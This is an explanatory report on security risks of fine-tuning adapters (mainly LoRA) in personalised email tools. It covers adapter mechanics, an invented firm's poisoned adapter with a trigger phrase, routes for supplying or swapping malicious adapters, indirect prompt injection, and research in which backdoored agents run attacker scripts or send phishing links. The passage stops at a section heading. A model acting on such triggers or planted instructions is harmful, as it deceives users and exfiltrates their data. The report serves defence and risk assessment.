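# Security risks of fine-tuning adapters in personalised email and messaging tools

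## How adapters change a language model, and how they can be attacked

A large language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies those numbers by matrices of stored values, called weights. A developer who wants the model to do one job well, such as drafting replies in a company's house style, can fine-tune it by training it further on examples of that job. Fine-tuning with an adapter takes fewer computing resources. The developer leaves the original model (the base model) unchanged, trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and adds them in when the model runs.

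Email and messaging tools can use adapters at several scales. A feature adapter serves one function, such as summarising mail, for every user of a product. An organisation adapter is tailored to one organisation's documents and messages, and a per-user adapter imitates one person's writing. At every scale, the adapter is a separate file from the base model, with its own maker and training data, and most of the security questions come from this separation.

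### What LoRA adds to a weight matrix

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each customised version of a model is as large as the original. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 GB per version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess about how much of that change a task really needs. They supposed that the change to each weight matrix has a low rank, which means that one can write it as the product of two thin matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains only the thin matrices:

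W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is a weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns, and it stays fixed during training. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it entry by entry. The developer chooses the rank r before training and keeps it far below d and k. The developer also chooses the constant α, which sets how strongly the adapter acts. Dividing α by r reduces the need to retune when the developer tries another rank. W′ is the matrix the model in effect uses once the adapter is in place. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model.

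A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the full matrix's total. The number of trained entries doubles if the rank doubles.

The share of weights trained is often smaller still for a whole model, because developers tend to adapt only some of its matrices. In an example in Hugging Face's *Quicktour*, a rank-8 adapter on one kind of matrix in a small Llama model has 524,288 trainable weights out of 1.24 billion, or about 0.04%. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which produced a 35 MB file. By their arithmetic, a hundred customised versions take up about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Such small adapters make it conceivable to give every user a separate one.

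LoRA is the most common kind of adapter, but *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses the word for a family of methods that train few weights and keep them modular. Bottleneck adapters, the design in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), are small layers with a narrow middle that the developer inserts into each block of the model. Prefix tuning trains vectors that go before the user's input and take up part of the model's context window. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains one such prefix per user.

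### Adapter files, loading and merging

Many developers train and load adapters with PEFT, a library from Hugging Face, which runs a large public hub for models. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, saving an adapter produces three files. The weights file holds A and B for every adapted matrix and nothing from the base model. It normally uses the safetensors format; an older alternative relies on Python's pickle utility, which has known security weaknesses. The configuration file records the rank, α, the layers the adapter attaches to and the name of the base model. The third file is a model card, which describes the adapter for human readers. The software does not need the card to load the adapter, and the publisher can write anything in it.

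Two entries in the configuration matter for security. The first is the base model's name. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a loading function that reads this name, fetches that model and puts the adapter on top. A developer who uses the function to load a stranger's adapter therefore lets the stranger choose the base model too. The sample configurations leave the base model's revision empty, so they don't fix which version is loaded. The second entry, "modules_to_save", lists layers that the adapter's developer trained in full alongside the adapter. An adapter that uses this entry can contain whole replacement layers, so the 0.78% figure from the worked example no longer describes what is in the file.

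One of the two ways to use an adapter is to load it beside the base model. Each adapted layer then computes Wx and (α/r)BAx separately for its input x and adds the results, leaving the base model's weights unchanged. The operator can switch between adapters, turn them all off, or serve requests for several adapters in one batch, which suits a server with one base model and thousands of users. This method takes some extra computing time.

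Merging means calculating W′ once and storing it in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the base model, but it is also as large. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide explains that the usual merging function in PEFT does not keep the adapter's weights in memory, so the operator can no longer turn the adapter off. Another function keeps them and allows the operator to unmerge. To judge whether a model with an unmerged adapter is safe, a tester can run the same email through it with the adapter on and off and compare the drafts. A tester who receives only a merged model must first find the exact base model it came from to make this comparison.

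### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

An invented example can introduce the terms used to describe attacks. A firm called Alder & Finch trains an organisation adapter to draft replies for its accounts office. Each training example pairs a supplier's message with the reply a clerk sent. When a supplier asks to change its bank details, the clerks always reply that they will telephone to confirm. An attacker wants the model to draft a reply that accepts the new details without a phone call.

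The attacker gets a few dozen extra pairs into the training set. In each, the supplier's message mentions "the Larkfield schedule" and the reply accepts new bank details without a call. This is data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). If the attack works, the adapter contains a backdoor, with the phrase as its trigger. It drafts the proper reply to ordinary requests but the attacker's reply to requests that mention the schedule.

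A trigger can be an ordinary feature of a message as well as an odd phrase. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used long text templates, topics and cues that carry across languages, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a pattern in the input. At Alder & Finch, the trigger could be any message about one particular building project, so a filter that looked for strange strings in the training data would find none.

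Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from "safety alignment drift", in which further training makes a model's behaviour less safe in general, without any trigger. The firm's adapter would have drifted if it became careless about bank details in all messages. An ordinary test set with a few requests involving bank details would reveal this drift but miss the backdoor, because none of the test messages would mention the schedule.

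For this reason researchers report two numbers. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker intended. Suppose the firm tests its adapter on 500 ordinary messages and finds 480 of the drafts acceptable. Its accuracy on clean inputs is then 96%. Someone who knew the trigger could also test 200 requests for a change of bank details that mention the schedule. If 190 of the drafts accept the change, the attack success rate is 95%. An adapter with no backdoor might also score 96% on the ordinary messages, so accuracy on clean inputs can't be used to distinguish it from the compromised one. The attack success rate means little without a baseline, which can be measured by running the same triggered messages through an adapter with no backdoor, since it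 will also get a few of them wrong by accident.

### Why few trained weights can do much harm

An adapter's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output, but not how far it can push the output in any one of them. So even an adapter with under 1% of a matrix's entries may change the model's behaviour substantially.

The smallest possible adapter has rank 1, so B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapter adds α(a·x)b to the layer's output, where a·x is one number that measures how strongly x points in the direction a. If that number is close to zero for ordinary messages, the adapter barely changes the output. If it is large for messages about the Larkfield schedule, the adapter adds a large multiple of b. This pair of vectors, 8,192 numbers for the matrix in the worked example, therefore has the form of a backdoor,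 with a setting the condition and b the response. Real training gives messier results, spread over many layers, but the adapter in each layer does the same multiplication.

The adapter also doesn't have to teach the model much. Any competent base model can already write a courteous note accepting new bank details, so the backdoor only has to change when it does so. Small adapters handle legitimate tasks well. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, Hu and colleagues got an average score of 87.2 from RoBERTa by training 0.3 million weights, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning of all 125 million. Dishonest tasks probably don't require training more weights than legitimate ones.

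In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained rank-16 adapters to label prompts as malicious or benign. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones raised the attack success rate from 1.7% to 100%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 95.7%. A lower rank helped somewhat. At rank 8, the same number of poisoned examples succeeded about half the time. The study used a small model that chose between two labels, so the count of 25 should not be assumed to hold for an adapter that drafts whole replies.

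### Three ways to reach an adapter

An attacker can supply a finished adapter, influence the data someone else uses to train one, or load or replace an adapter on the server that runs the tool. These attacks require quite different kinds of access.

An attacker can supply a finished adapter without any access to the victim's systems, by uploading it to a public hub from which the victim downloads it. In Lelle's threat model, the attacker controls the training data and procedure, can test the adapter before publishing it, and writes its description. The attacker can therefore keep retraining until the backdoor works and the accuracy on clean inputs looks normal. The attacker cannot alter the base model, since anyone can check its published weights against a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A malicious adapter may also appear to come from a known supplier. OWASP's *LLM03:2025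 Supply Chain*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes attackers who take over a supplier's account, open a similar-looking one, or infiltrate a legitimate supplier while it is producing an adapter.

To influence the training data, an attacker needs a way to add examples to the set but doesn't need to see the weights. Li and colleagues call this the most common assumption in the research literature. It fits email well, because outsiders write much of what is in a mailbox. How much an outsider can do depends on what the developer trains on. At Alder & Finch, an outsider can write the supplier's half of a training pair, but a clerk writes the reply, which is the part that contains the poison. The attacker would need a clerk's account, a dishonest clerk, or a way to trick honest clerks into writing the desired reply. An attacker would not face that obstacle if the adapter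 were trained only on incoming mail.

To replace or load an adapter on the server, an attacker needs either write access to the tool's adapter storage or permission to use the function that loads adapters. OWASP points out that popular serving software, such as vLLM, can download an adapter and apply it to a model that is already running. Hugging Face documents a feature that saves memory and time by swapping new weights into an existing adapter's slot without changing the slot's name. If an attacker used this feature, the operator's list of adapters would look unchanged, and a check of the base model's digest would still pass because the base model is untouched. The attacker still has to train a malicious adapter beforehand, but does not have to persuade anybody to choose it.

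The number of people an attack reaches depends more on the type of adapter than on the attack route. A malicious feature adapter affects every user of the product, while a malicious per-user adapter affects one mailbox, although that may be the only mailbox the attacker wants.

### What changes when the tool handles mail

A backdoor is of little use to an attacker who cannot deliver the trigger. With a mail tool, anyone who knows the victim's address can send a message containing the trigger, choose when to send it, and try again later. Lelle's threat model assumes that the attacker cannot put text into a particular victim's prompts, which is reasonable for many applications but false for mail tools.

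Text from strangers is a danger to such tools even without an adapter. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model will read, which they call indirect prompt injection. A backdoored adapter makes the attacker's message much harder to spot, because the message no longer has to contain an instruction. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model would not stop a supplier's note that mentions a payment schedule.

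The same tool can read private data. To draft a good reply, it needs the earlier messages in the thread, and often it can search the rest of the mailbox, which may contain contracts, medical letters and password-reset links. A backdoor could make the model include some of this data in a reply addressed to the attacker. It could also mislead third parties, who have good reason to trust a reply sent from the user's own address in something close to the user's style. For example, if Alder & Finch confirms a change of bank details in writing, the recipient has no reason to ask who drafted the message.

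A clerk who checks each reply before sending it has a fair chance of noticing that the promise to telephone is missing. But some tools let the model make tool calls, which are requests to other software to do something such as send an email, so the backdoor's output can become an action before anyone has looked at it. Reviewing drafts is also a weaker safeguard once a model can make tool calls, because the draft may not reveal them. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), a software vendor's laboratory demonstration with invented data, reproduces an adapter that secretly transfers data while the user sees a normal reply.

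## Choosing how to personalise: adapters, retrieved messages or written instructions

Context-based personalisation imitates a user's writing without changing the model's weights. The tool can put some of the user's old messages into the prompt as examples, or add a written description such as "short sentences, first names, no exclamation marks". An adapter stores similar information as weights, which keeps the prompt short but makes the information impossible to read. Whether an adapter is worth using depends mostly on how much it improves the drafts, and the gains measured so far are modest.

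### What Apple and Google disclose about their products

Apple (2024) described its adapters when it introduced Apple Intelligence, the AI features of its phones and computers. The base model on the device had about 3 billion weights. Apple trained LoRA adapters to summarise emails, messages and notifications, since each needs a slightly different summary, and the device loaded whichever adapter the task required. A rank-16 adapter took up tens of megabytes. Larger models on Apple's servers wrote the training summaries, and Apple filtered out the poor ones. These are feature adapters, and Apple describes no step that trains them on the individual user's mail. It mentions no adapter for replies and says it had none focused on composition.

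Apple's adapters also restored accuracy that the base model had lost when Apple compressed it to an average of 3.7 bits per weight. Apple started each feature adapter from another adapter that recovered this accuracy. Switching off such an adapter brings the compression errors back, so a tester who compares drafts with the adapter on and off would see some differences unrelated to the feature.

In June 2026 Apple announced that Smart Reply, which suggests quick replies in Mail and Messages, could draw on the user's writing style. 9to5Mac lists this among the changes to Messages in iOS 27. Apple also advertises that Siri can match a user's style, punctuation and tone when it drafts in either app. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026), the writing suggestions adapt to how the user normally writes to each contact.

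Apple does not explain the method in any of these announcements. In its technical overview of the 2026 models, Apple mentions adapters only for image features and repeats that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data. That promise would not rule out a small adapter trained on the phone for one person, because such an adapter is not a foundation model. Putting a few old messages into the prompt would be equally consistent with what Apple has said.

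Google says that Gmail's Suggested Replies match the tone and style of the user's past emails. The feature also uses facts from the mailbox, such as flight times and booking codes, and a "Sources" button lists the emails used for a suggestion. Gmail therefore retrieves messages for their facts, but Google doesn't explain how it matches the user's style. It could use the same retrieved messages, a stored description of the style, or an adapter.

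Android's shared on-device model accepts LoRA adapters, according to *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study by current and former Google staff. A developer can therefore attach an adapter to the model, but this is not evidence that any mail app has one for each user.

Feature adapters are established in at least one large product, but neither Apple nor Google documents a per-user adapter in a mail or messaging feature. Per-user adapters look, for now, like a research method. One research system, Panza, comes close to a product. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) describes it as an email assistant that runs entirely on the user's machine and combines fine-tuning with retrieved messages. Anyone assessing a commercial tool that promises "your style" should ask the vendor whether it stores the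 style as text or as weights, because most of the differences in this section depend on that choice.

### How researchers make an adapter for one person

The most direct method is to train an adapter for each user. In OPPU, the developer first adapts a model to the task with data from many users, then trains a private adapter on one user's history and uses it for all that user's requests. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, ran OPPU with 4.19 million trained weights per user, or about 8 MB at two bytes per weight. Per-Pcs instead assembles a person's adapter from pieces of other people's adapters.

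P2P instead generates the adapter with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, on many users. It can then turn a new user's profile and retrieved history into an adapter without training on that user.

Augenstein and colleagues designed a hypernetwork small enough for a phone. It reads eight examples of what a user has written and works as follows:

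1. The phone's own language model processes the examples, with a small extra adapter that makes it act as an encoder. The average of its outputs is one vector that represents the user.
2. A bank of small two-layer networks converts the vector into the A and B matrices of a LoRA adapter, with one network for each matrix.
3. The phone stores the resulting adapter and attaches it to the language model whenever the user makes a request. It can then delete the hypernetwork's extra weights.

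Each small network reduces the user's vector to 16 numbers before expanding it into a matrix. In effect, those 16 numbers determine how to mix a set of stock matrices that the hypernetwork learned from other people. For the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, the hypernetwork adds 14.1 million weights to the phone and produces a rank-4 adapter with 630,272 weights.

Training takes place on servers. At each step, the hypernetwork generates adapters for a group of users from some of their examples. The training software then attaches each adapter to the language model, measures how well the model predicts other texts by the same user, and adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the error. The researchers got better results when they also trained the hypernetwork to imitate a model that had the user's examples in its prompt.

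Augenstein and colleagues consider ordinary fine-tuning infeasible on phones because it needs far more memory than running a model does. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB of memory in total, and the weights of one typical on-device model take up 3.2 GB. This limit may be shifting. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) studies sustained training on a phone.

### How much better the drafts become

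Augenstein and colleagues compared the methods on product reviews, Reddit posts and titles of scholarly articles, using test users who were absent from the training data. They scored the output with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated text shares with the text the person really wrote. These are the scores for the 1-billion-weight model with rank-4 adapters:

| Method | Reviews | Reddit posts | Titles |
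|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 23.12 | 22.91 | 5.43 |
| One adapter shared by all users | 33.06 | 26.68 | 41.23 |
| Shared adapter, with the user's examples in the prompt | 32.57 | 23.06 | 41.03 |
| Adapter trained for each user | 33.27 | 26.84 | 41.29 |
| Adapter generated for each user | 34.08 | 27.70 | 41.74 |

Most of the improvement comes from the shared adapter, which contains nothing about the individual. On reviews, it added about ten points to the base model's score, and the generated personal adapter added one more. Across twelve combinations of task, model and rank, the generated adapter beat the shared one by 0.05 to 1.4 points and examples in the prompt by 0.3 to 4.6 points. It improved scores for 70% to 87% of users on reviews and Reddit posts, but for little more than half on titles.

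The generated adapters did carry user-specific information. When the researchers gave the hypernetwork another user's examples, the score on reviews fell from 34.08 to 31.93, below the shared adapter's score.

The experiment put two of the baselines at a disadvantage. The separately trained adapters beat the shared one by at most 0.21 points, but each was trained on only eight examples for two steps, so this result is weak evidence about adapters trained on years of sent mail. The prompts with examples were given to models with one or two billion weights, and Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that small models are poor at learning from examples in a prompt. Such prompts would probably work better in a tool that calls a large model on a server.

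The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. An alternative to ROUGE-1 is the probability the model assigns to the words the user actually wrote. On reviews, examples in the prompt improved this for 98% of users compared with the shared adapter alone, while the generated adapter improved it for only 40%. The order is reversed under ROUGE-1, which also rewards a draft for mentioning the right things, whether or not it sounds like the user.

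Chakravorty measured style more directly, for one scientist. His system had three small language models paraphrase 487 paragraphs from the scientist's papers, then trained rank-8 adapters to turn the machine-sounding paraphrases back into the originals. He tested the adapters on 219 pairs from 73 held-back paragraphs, with base models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Every model scored between 0.689 and 0.695 on a composite measure of style and preserved content, so a bigger base model brought no consistent benefit.

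The scores for personal style were disappointing. A classifier trained to tell the scientist's paragraphs from the machine versions gave the rewritten text a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being his, which is close to chance. Five chatbots also rated how machine-written the paragraphs seemed, from 0 to 10, and gave averages of 6.85 for the machine versions, 5.34 for the rewritten ones and 3.47 for the scientist's originals. The adapters had removed some of the machine's mannerisms but restored few of the scientist's. Chakravorty did not test a base model without an adapter or one with examples in its prompt, so even this partial success might be possible without an adapter. Many of the papers also had co-authors, which made the style that the adapters had to learn less distinct.

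Sui and colleagues offer better evidence for personal weights. They compared several methods on LaMP, a set of personalisation tests, using Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from 2023. The table gives ROUGE-1 for the three tests that involve writing, with the scores multiplied by 100:

| Method | News headlines | Scholarly titles | Paraphrased tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adaptation to the task | 18.6 | 47.7 | 52.0 |
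| The same, with retrieved history in the prompt | 19.8 | 50.4 | 56.1 |
| Adapter trained for each user (OPPU) | 21.6 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| Adapter assembled from pieces (Per-Pcs) | 18.7 | 48.2 | 52.2 |
| Adapter generated for each user (P2P) | 21.3 | 51.8 | 54.8 |
| Shared components and eight personal numbers (LINEUP) | 22.2 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

Private adapters scored 1.8 points higher than retrieved history on headlines and 3.1 points higher on titles. On tweets, the task most like imitating somebody's voice, the difference was 0.3 points, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. Generated adapters did worse than retrieved history on tweets. None of these tasks involved email, and newer base models may use retrieved examples better than Llama 2 does.

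The bottom row is Sui and colleagues' own method, LINEUP, which came from asking how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They trained private adapters for many people and found that much of each one was also present in other users' adapters. Thirty-two directions learned from one group of users, or 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, compared with 0.78% for random directions.

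LINEUP stores the common part once, as a bank of 32 small low-rank components. It uses the user's history to select candidates from the bank and the current request to determine how the model mixes four of them. Only eight numbers have to be fitted to each user. With a single item of history, LINEUP classified news articles with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for OPPU, so it may suit new employees who have sent little mail. These are the first results for a new method, from the team that invented it, and other researchers may not find that it wins every comparison.

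On present evidence, a full private adapter is hard to justify on quality. A shared adapter provides most of the benefit on small models. Retrieved messages come close to private adapters on the task most closely related to style, and LINEUP did better than either using sixteen bytes per person.

### What each option costs to run

Examples in a prompt add processing to every request. Augenstein and colleagues allowed up to eight examples and 3,200 tokens (words or parts of words), all of which the model must process before it starts to write. The delay is a real problem on a phone, while on a server the main concern is the added expense. A written description of about a hundred words adds hardly any processing.

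Storage is a weak argument against adapters for a single firm. Sui and colleagues calculate that OPPU would need 8.6 GB for 1,024 users, compared with 151 MB for LINEUP, and an ordinary laptop can hold either. The difference matters for a service with millions of users.

Training an adapter also takes little time or hardware. On one laptop graphics processor, Chakravorty trained the adapter for his smallest model in under 10 minutes and the one for his largest in 68. Retraining is the larger burden, because an adapter fits only the base model on which the developer trained it, so everyone needs a new adapter when the base model changes. Apple has few feature adapters, but it still built special infrastructure to retrain, test and deploy its adapters whenever the base model or the training data changed. A firm that gives each employee a private adapter has to test one for every employee.

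### Hostile text in the prompt and hostile examples in the weights

Indirect prompt injection works only if the hostile text is in the model's context when it drafts a reply. If Alder & Finch, the invented firm from the previous section, receives a message with a hidden instruction, the model reads it only when the tool answers that message or retrieves it as background for another reply. Once someone deletes the message, the instruction can't affect the next draft.

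If an attacker poisons an adapter's training data, deleting the hostile examples from the mailbox afterwards doesn't change the adapter's weights. Any resulting backdoor lasts until somebody retrains the adapter on clean data or stops using it.

Poisoning is harder to start, however. Prompt injection may take only one message containing an instruction, whereas poisoning an adapter that drafts replies probably takes several examples and some influence over what employees write.

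In context-based tools, an injection can last longer than one draft. A search function may retrieve the same hostile message every week for as long as it stays in the mailbox. If a tool asks a model to write the style description from old mail, the model could copy a hostile instruction into it, and every later prompt would then include that instruction. In both cases, though, the attack is text in a known place, so an investigator can search for it and remove it.

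An adapter does not protect a tool against prompt injection, because the model still has to read the message it is answering. Alder & Finch would face that risk with or without an adapter, and training one would add the risk of poisoning. An adapter does remove the need to retrieve style examples, each of which could contain hostile text. But the firm can get most of that benefit more cheaply by taking style examples only from mail the user has sent and cutting off the quoted message below each reply, which is usually the only part an outsider wrote.

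Generated adapters have a different weak point. In the design by Augenstein and colleagues, one planted example would make up an eighth of what the hypernetwork reads about a user, and it would take effect without any training run. The phone can undo the damage just as quickly by generating a new adapter from clean examples. The narrow 16-number stage might also make it hard to plant an arbitrary backdoor through one user's examples, because the adapter can only be a mixture of matrices the hypernetwork has already learned. The same reasoning applies to LINEUP's eight numbers. Neither team reports testing this, so relying on it would be unwise. In both designs, an attacker who corrupted the shared part could reach every user at once.

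### Inspecting the style information and deleting it

| Option | Where the style information is | How to inspect it | How to remove one message's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | A short text for each user | Read it | Edit the text |
| Retrieved messages | The mailbox and its search index | List the messages used for a draft | Delete the message from both |
| Organisation adapter | One set of weights for all staff | Test its behaviour | Retrain it for everyone |
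| Adapter trained for each user | One set of weights per person | Test each adapter | Retrain that person's adapter |
| Adapter generated for each user | One set of weights per person, and the hypernetwork | Test the adapters and the hypernetwork | Generate a new adapter, and retrain the hypernetwork if it learned from the message |

An employee can read a description of her style in a minute and object to it. She can also look at four retrieved messages and see why a draft came out oddly. Gmail makes this possible by listing the sources for each suggestion, although users can't edit the list. Nobody can read 4.19 million weights this way, and LINEUP's eight numbers are no easier to interpret. Sui and colleagues suggest that separating shared components from personal codes could help with auditing, but they have not demonstrated this.

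The difficulty of deletion depends on whether the firm must remove one employee's data or a single message. When an employee leaves, the firm can delete her private adapter as a single file, which is much easier than removing her influence from an organisation adapter. Erasing one message is harder. If a client asks the firm to delete a confidential email, an adapter trained on it may have memorised parts of the text. The firm would then have to retrain that employee's adapter without the email, and would need a record of which messages went into it. With retrieval, the firm deletes the message from the mailbox and the index.

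The hypernetwork makes deletion harder. Augenstein and colleagues recommend training a production version on real users' data, so that new users are less likely to be unlike anyone in the training set. They add that this would require privacy protections, and leave the study of one such protection to future work. Deleting a user's generated adapter would not remove any influence that user's data had on the hypernetwork.

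### A choice for a firm of 500 people

Suppose Alder & Finch, a firm with 500 employees, uses a tool that sends drafting requests to a large model on a server. The firm wants each draft to sound like the employee who will send it, and an employee approves every message. The firm should begin with written descriptions of each employee's style and retrieved sent mail, and should not train per-user adapters.

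Each employee gets a description of about 150 words, which the tool can propose and the employee must approve. For each draft, the tool adds up to four of the employee's sent messages, without the quoted text below them. It looks first for messages to the same recipient, because people write differently to clients and colleagues. This also reduces the chance that the model will copy one client's details into a message to another. The employee can open a list of the messages that the tool used.

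If the description and examples total 1,000 tokens and each of the firm's 500 employees asks for 20 drafts a day, the firm pays for 10 million extra input tokens daily. Avoiding this noticeable cost would be the firm's main saving from using adapters.

Achieving the saving would take a lot of work. Chakravorty needed about 36 minutes to train an adapter for a 3-billion-weight model. At that rate, training 500 adapters on one machine would take about 297 hours, or more than twelve days, and the firm would have to retrain them all whenever it changed the base model. Testing would take longer. The previous section's tests used 700 messages in all, so repeating them for every employee would mean grading 350,000 drafts, and the firm would still have to guess what the trigger might be.

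If staff across the firm have the same complaints about the drafts, such as wrong terminology or clumsy invoice layouts, the firm should first try to fix these with written instructions. If that fails, one organisation adapter, trained on replies that somebody has checked, is a reasonable next step, because it leaves a single file to test and protect. The firm shouldn't expect the ten-point gain from the Google study, which started from a very small model.

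A pilot could show whether private adapters are worth reconsidering. Forty volunteers would each supply 25 messages they had already answered, which the firm would keep out of the training data. For each message, the volunteer would see one draft from the prompt-based tool and one from a private adapter, without knowing which is which, and pick the one she would rather send. This would yield 1,000 comparisons, and training the forty adapters would take about a day at Chakravorty's rate. The firm should decide beforehand how many preferences the adapter needs, perhaps 600. A 520 to 480 result in the adapter's favour would not justify the extra training and testing.

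The choice would be different if the firm's mail could not leave its employees' phones. The tool would then depend on a small model, which makes poor use of examples and slows down with long prompts. Augenstein and colleagues found an advantage for generated adapters under these conditions. Even so, the firm should first try one shared adapter with a short written description for each person, and add personal adapters only if the volunteers can tell the difference.

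## Taking adapters from other people: what a malicious one can do

A firm that wants an adapter can train its own or use one made by somebody else. A ready-made adapter saves the work of collecting and checking examples, and many are free to download. But the firm then runs a stranger's weights in a tool that reads its mail. Researchers have found several ways to hide harmful behaviour in a useful adapter, and two companies have demonstrated one that makes an assistant email confidential data to an outsider. There is far less evidence on whether criminals have tried any of this.

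### How adapters reach a tool

The best-known public source of adapters is Hugging Face's hub, which had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). It is hard to say exactly how many of these models are adapters, but *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters in the hundreds of thousands.

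An undated table on the hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, counts adapters by the organisation that made the base model. It lists 94,320 for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, 38,865 for Google's models and 13,225 for Meta's. The top eight organisations have 194,319, of which 37,779 are for image models from Black Forest Labs, and some of the others may be for image models too. The table is probably from spring 2026, since it gives Qwen 134,553 derivatives of all kinds, while a later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448 and says the total grew by about 200 a day in the first seven months of 2026.

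Many of these files would not work for the person who downloads them. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) audited 80 randomly chosen adapters, 40 for each of two families of base model, and only 6 passed. The most common fault was that the adapter did not match the base model used in the audit, although it might work with another version. These failures are not evidence of malice, but someone who searches the hub by model name may have to try several adapters before finding one that works, and each attempt is another chance to load a malicious one.

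Developers also share adapters privately. Red Hat mentions attaching them to pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code repository), packing them into container images (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run) and putting them in cloud storage buckets. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes an unnamed company that uses hundreds of adapters across hundreds of products with millions of customers. Large cloud providers also store and run adapters for their customers.

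A firm can keep its approved adapters in a private registry, which limits who can add or replace files but doesn't protect against a bad adapter that an employee copied in from a public hub. A mail app's vendor could also deliver a feature adapter in an ordinary update. Users would not choose that adapter and might not know it exists, so only the vendor's staff could question its origin.

### Why people try unknown adapters

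*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a backdoor is easier to spread in an adapter than in a whole language model. Few people will download a whole model from an unknown publisher when Meta and Alibaba give away well-tested ones.

Adapters are small and easy to swap, so trying a dozen takes little effort. No adapter publisher has the reputation that Meta has for base models. For a narrow purpose, such as imitating a particular fictional character, the only adapter available may come from a stranger.

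Users also have little information to help them choose. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined 311 adapters and found that about 89% were published without the data or processing code needed to repeat the training. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports that people using sites that share adapters for image models typically choose by preview pictures, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to check that an adapter is safe.

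Liu and colleagues base their argument on incentives and the habits of hobbyists, many of whom run role-playing models at home, and did not survey companies. A firm's purchasing rules might keep unknown adapters out of its products, but a developer building a prototype may not think of such a small file as software.

### An adapter that misuses tools

In *The Philosopher's Stone* (2023, published at the security conference NDSS in 2025), Dong, Xue and colleagues tried to make adapters that people would want to download and that would misbehave when triggered. They assume the attacker has one consumer graphics card and cannot see the victim's prompts, but can guess what people will use the adapter for. The attacker also knows how open-source agent software words its instructions to the model, because anyone can read the code.

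Dong and colleagues developed two methods. An attacker with suitable training data can use a stronger language model to rewrite the poisoned examples so that they read naturally. An attacker without such data can use the second method, FUSION, which trains a heavily poisoned adapter on unrelated text and adds its weights to those of a popular, benign adapter. The benign weights preserve the useful skill and weaken the effect of the poisoned ones, so the bad behaviour seldom appears on ordinary inputs.

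For the experiments with tools, Dong and colleagues used the 33-billion-weight version of LLaMA, a Meta model from 2023, and LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software. In one case, the user asked the agent to install a common program, and the backdoored agent downloaded and ran a script of the attacker's choice, which was harmless in the experiment. They tested 100 rewordings of the request. With FUSION, 99% of the responses contained the attacker's download command, and 86% would have run successfully. The command never appeared in the responses to 100 unrelated requests.

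The other case is closer to a mail tool, because the agent could send messages through Gmail. The user asked it to send a short, routine email to a particular person, and the attacker wanted it to send that person a friendly note with a phishing link instead. FUSION failed at this. A simpler attack, which only trained the adapter on poisoned examples, produced the link in 45% of responses in one setting and 63% in another, and failed in a third. Dong and colleagues suspect that the long instructions for the email tool interfered with the training.

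Those percentages count responses that contain the link, which is easier than producing an email that the software can send. In the installation case, one version of the simple attack produced the right text 77% of the time but a working command only 52%. The rate of sendable phishing emails may therefore have been well below 63%. However, LLaMA was poor at using tools by current standards. A newer model would probably follow long instructions better, which would also help an attacker.

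Attacks that only changed the text of a reply were more reliable. After training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, a medical adapter for the Chinese model ChatGLM2 recommended the attacker's drug in more than 92.5% of triggered replies. Across all the text attacks, the attacker's message appeared in fewer than 1% of replies to clean inputs. Thirty volunteers compared clean and backdoored models' replies to ordinary prompts and could hardly tell which were which.

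### One backdoor added to many adapters

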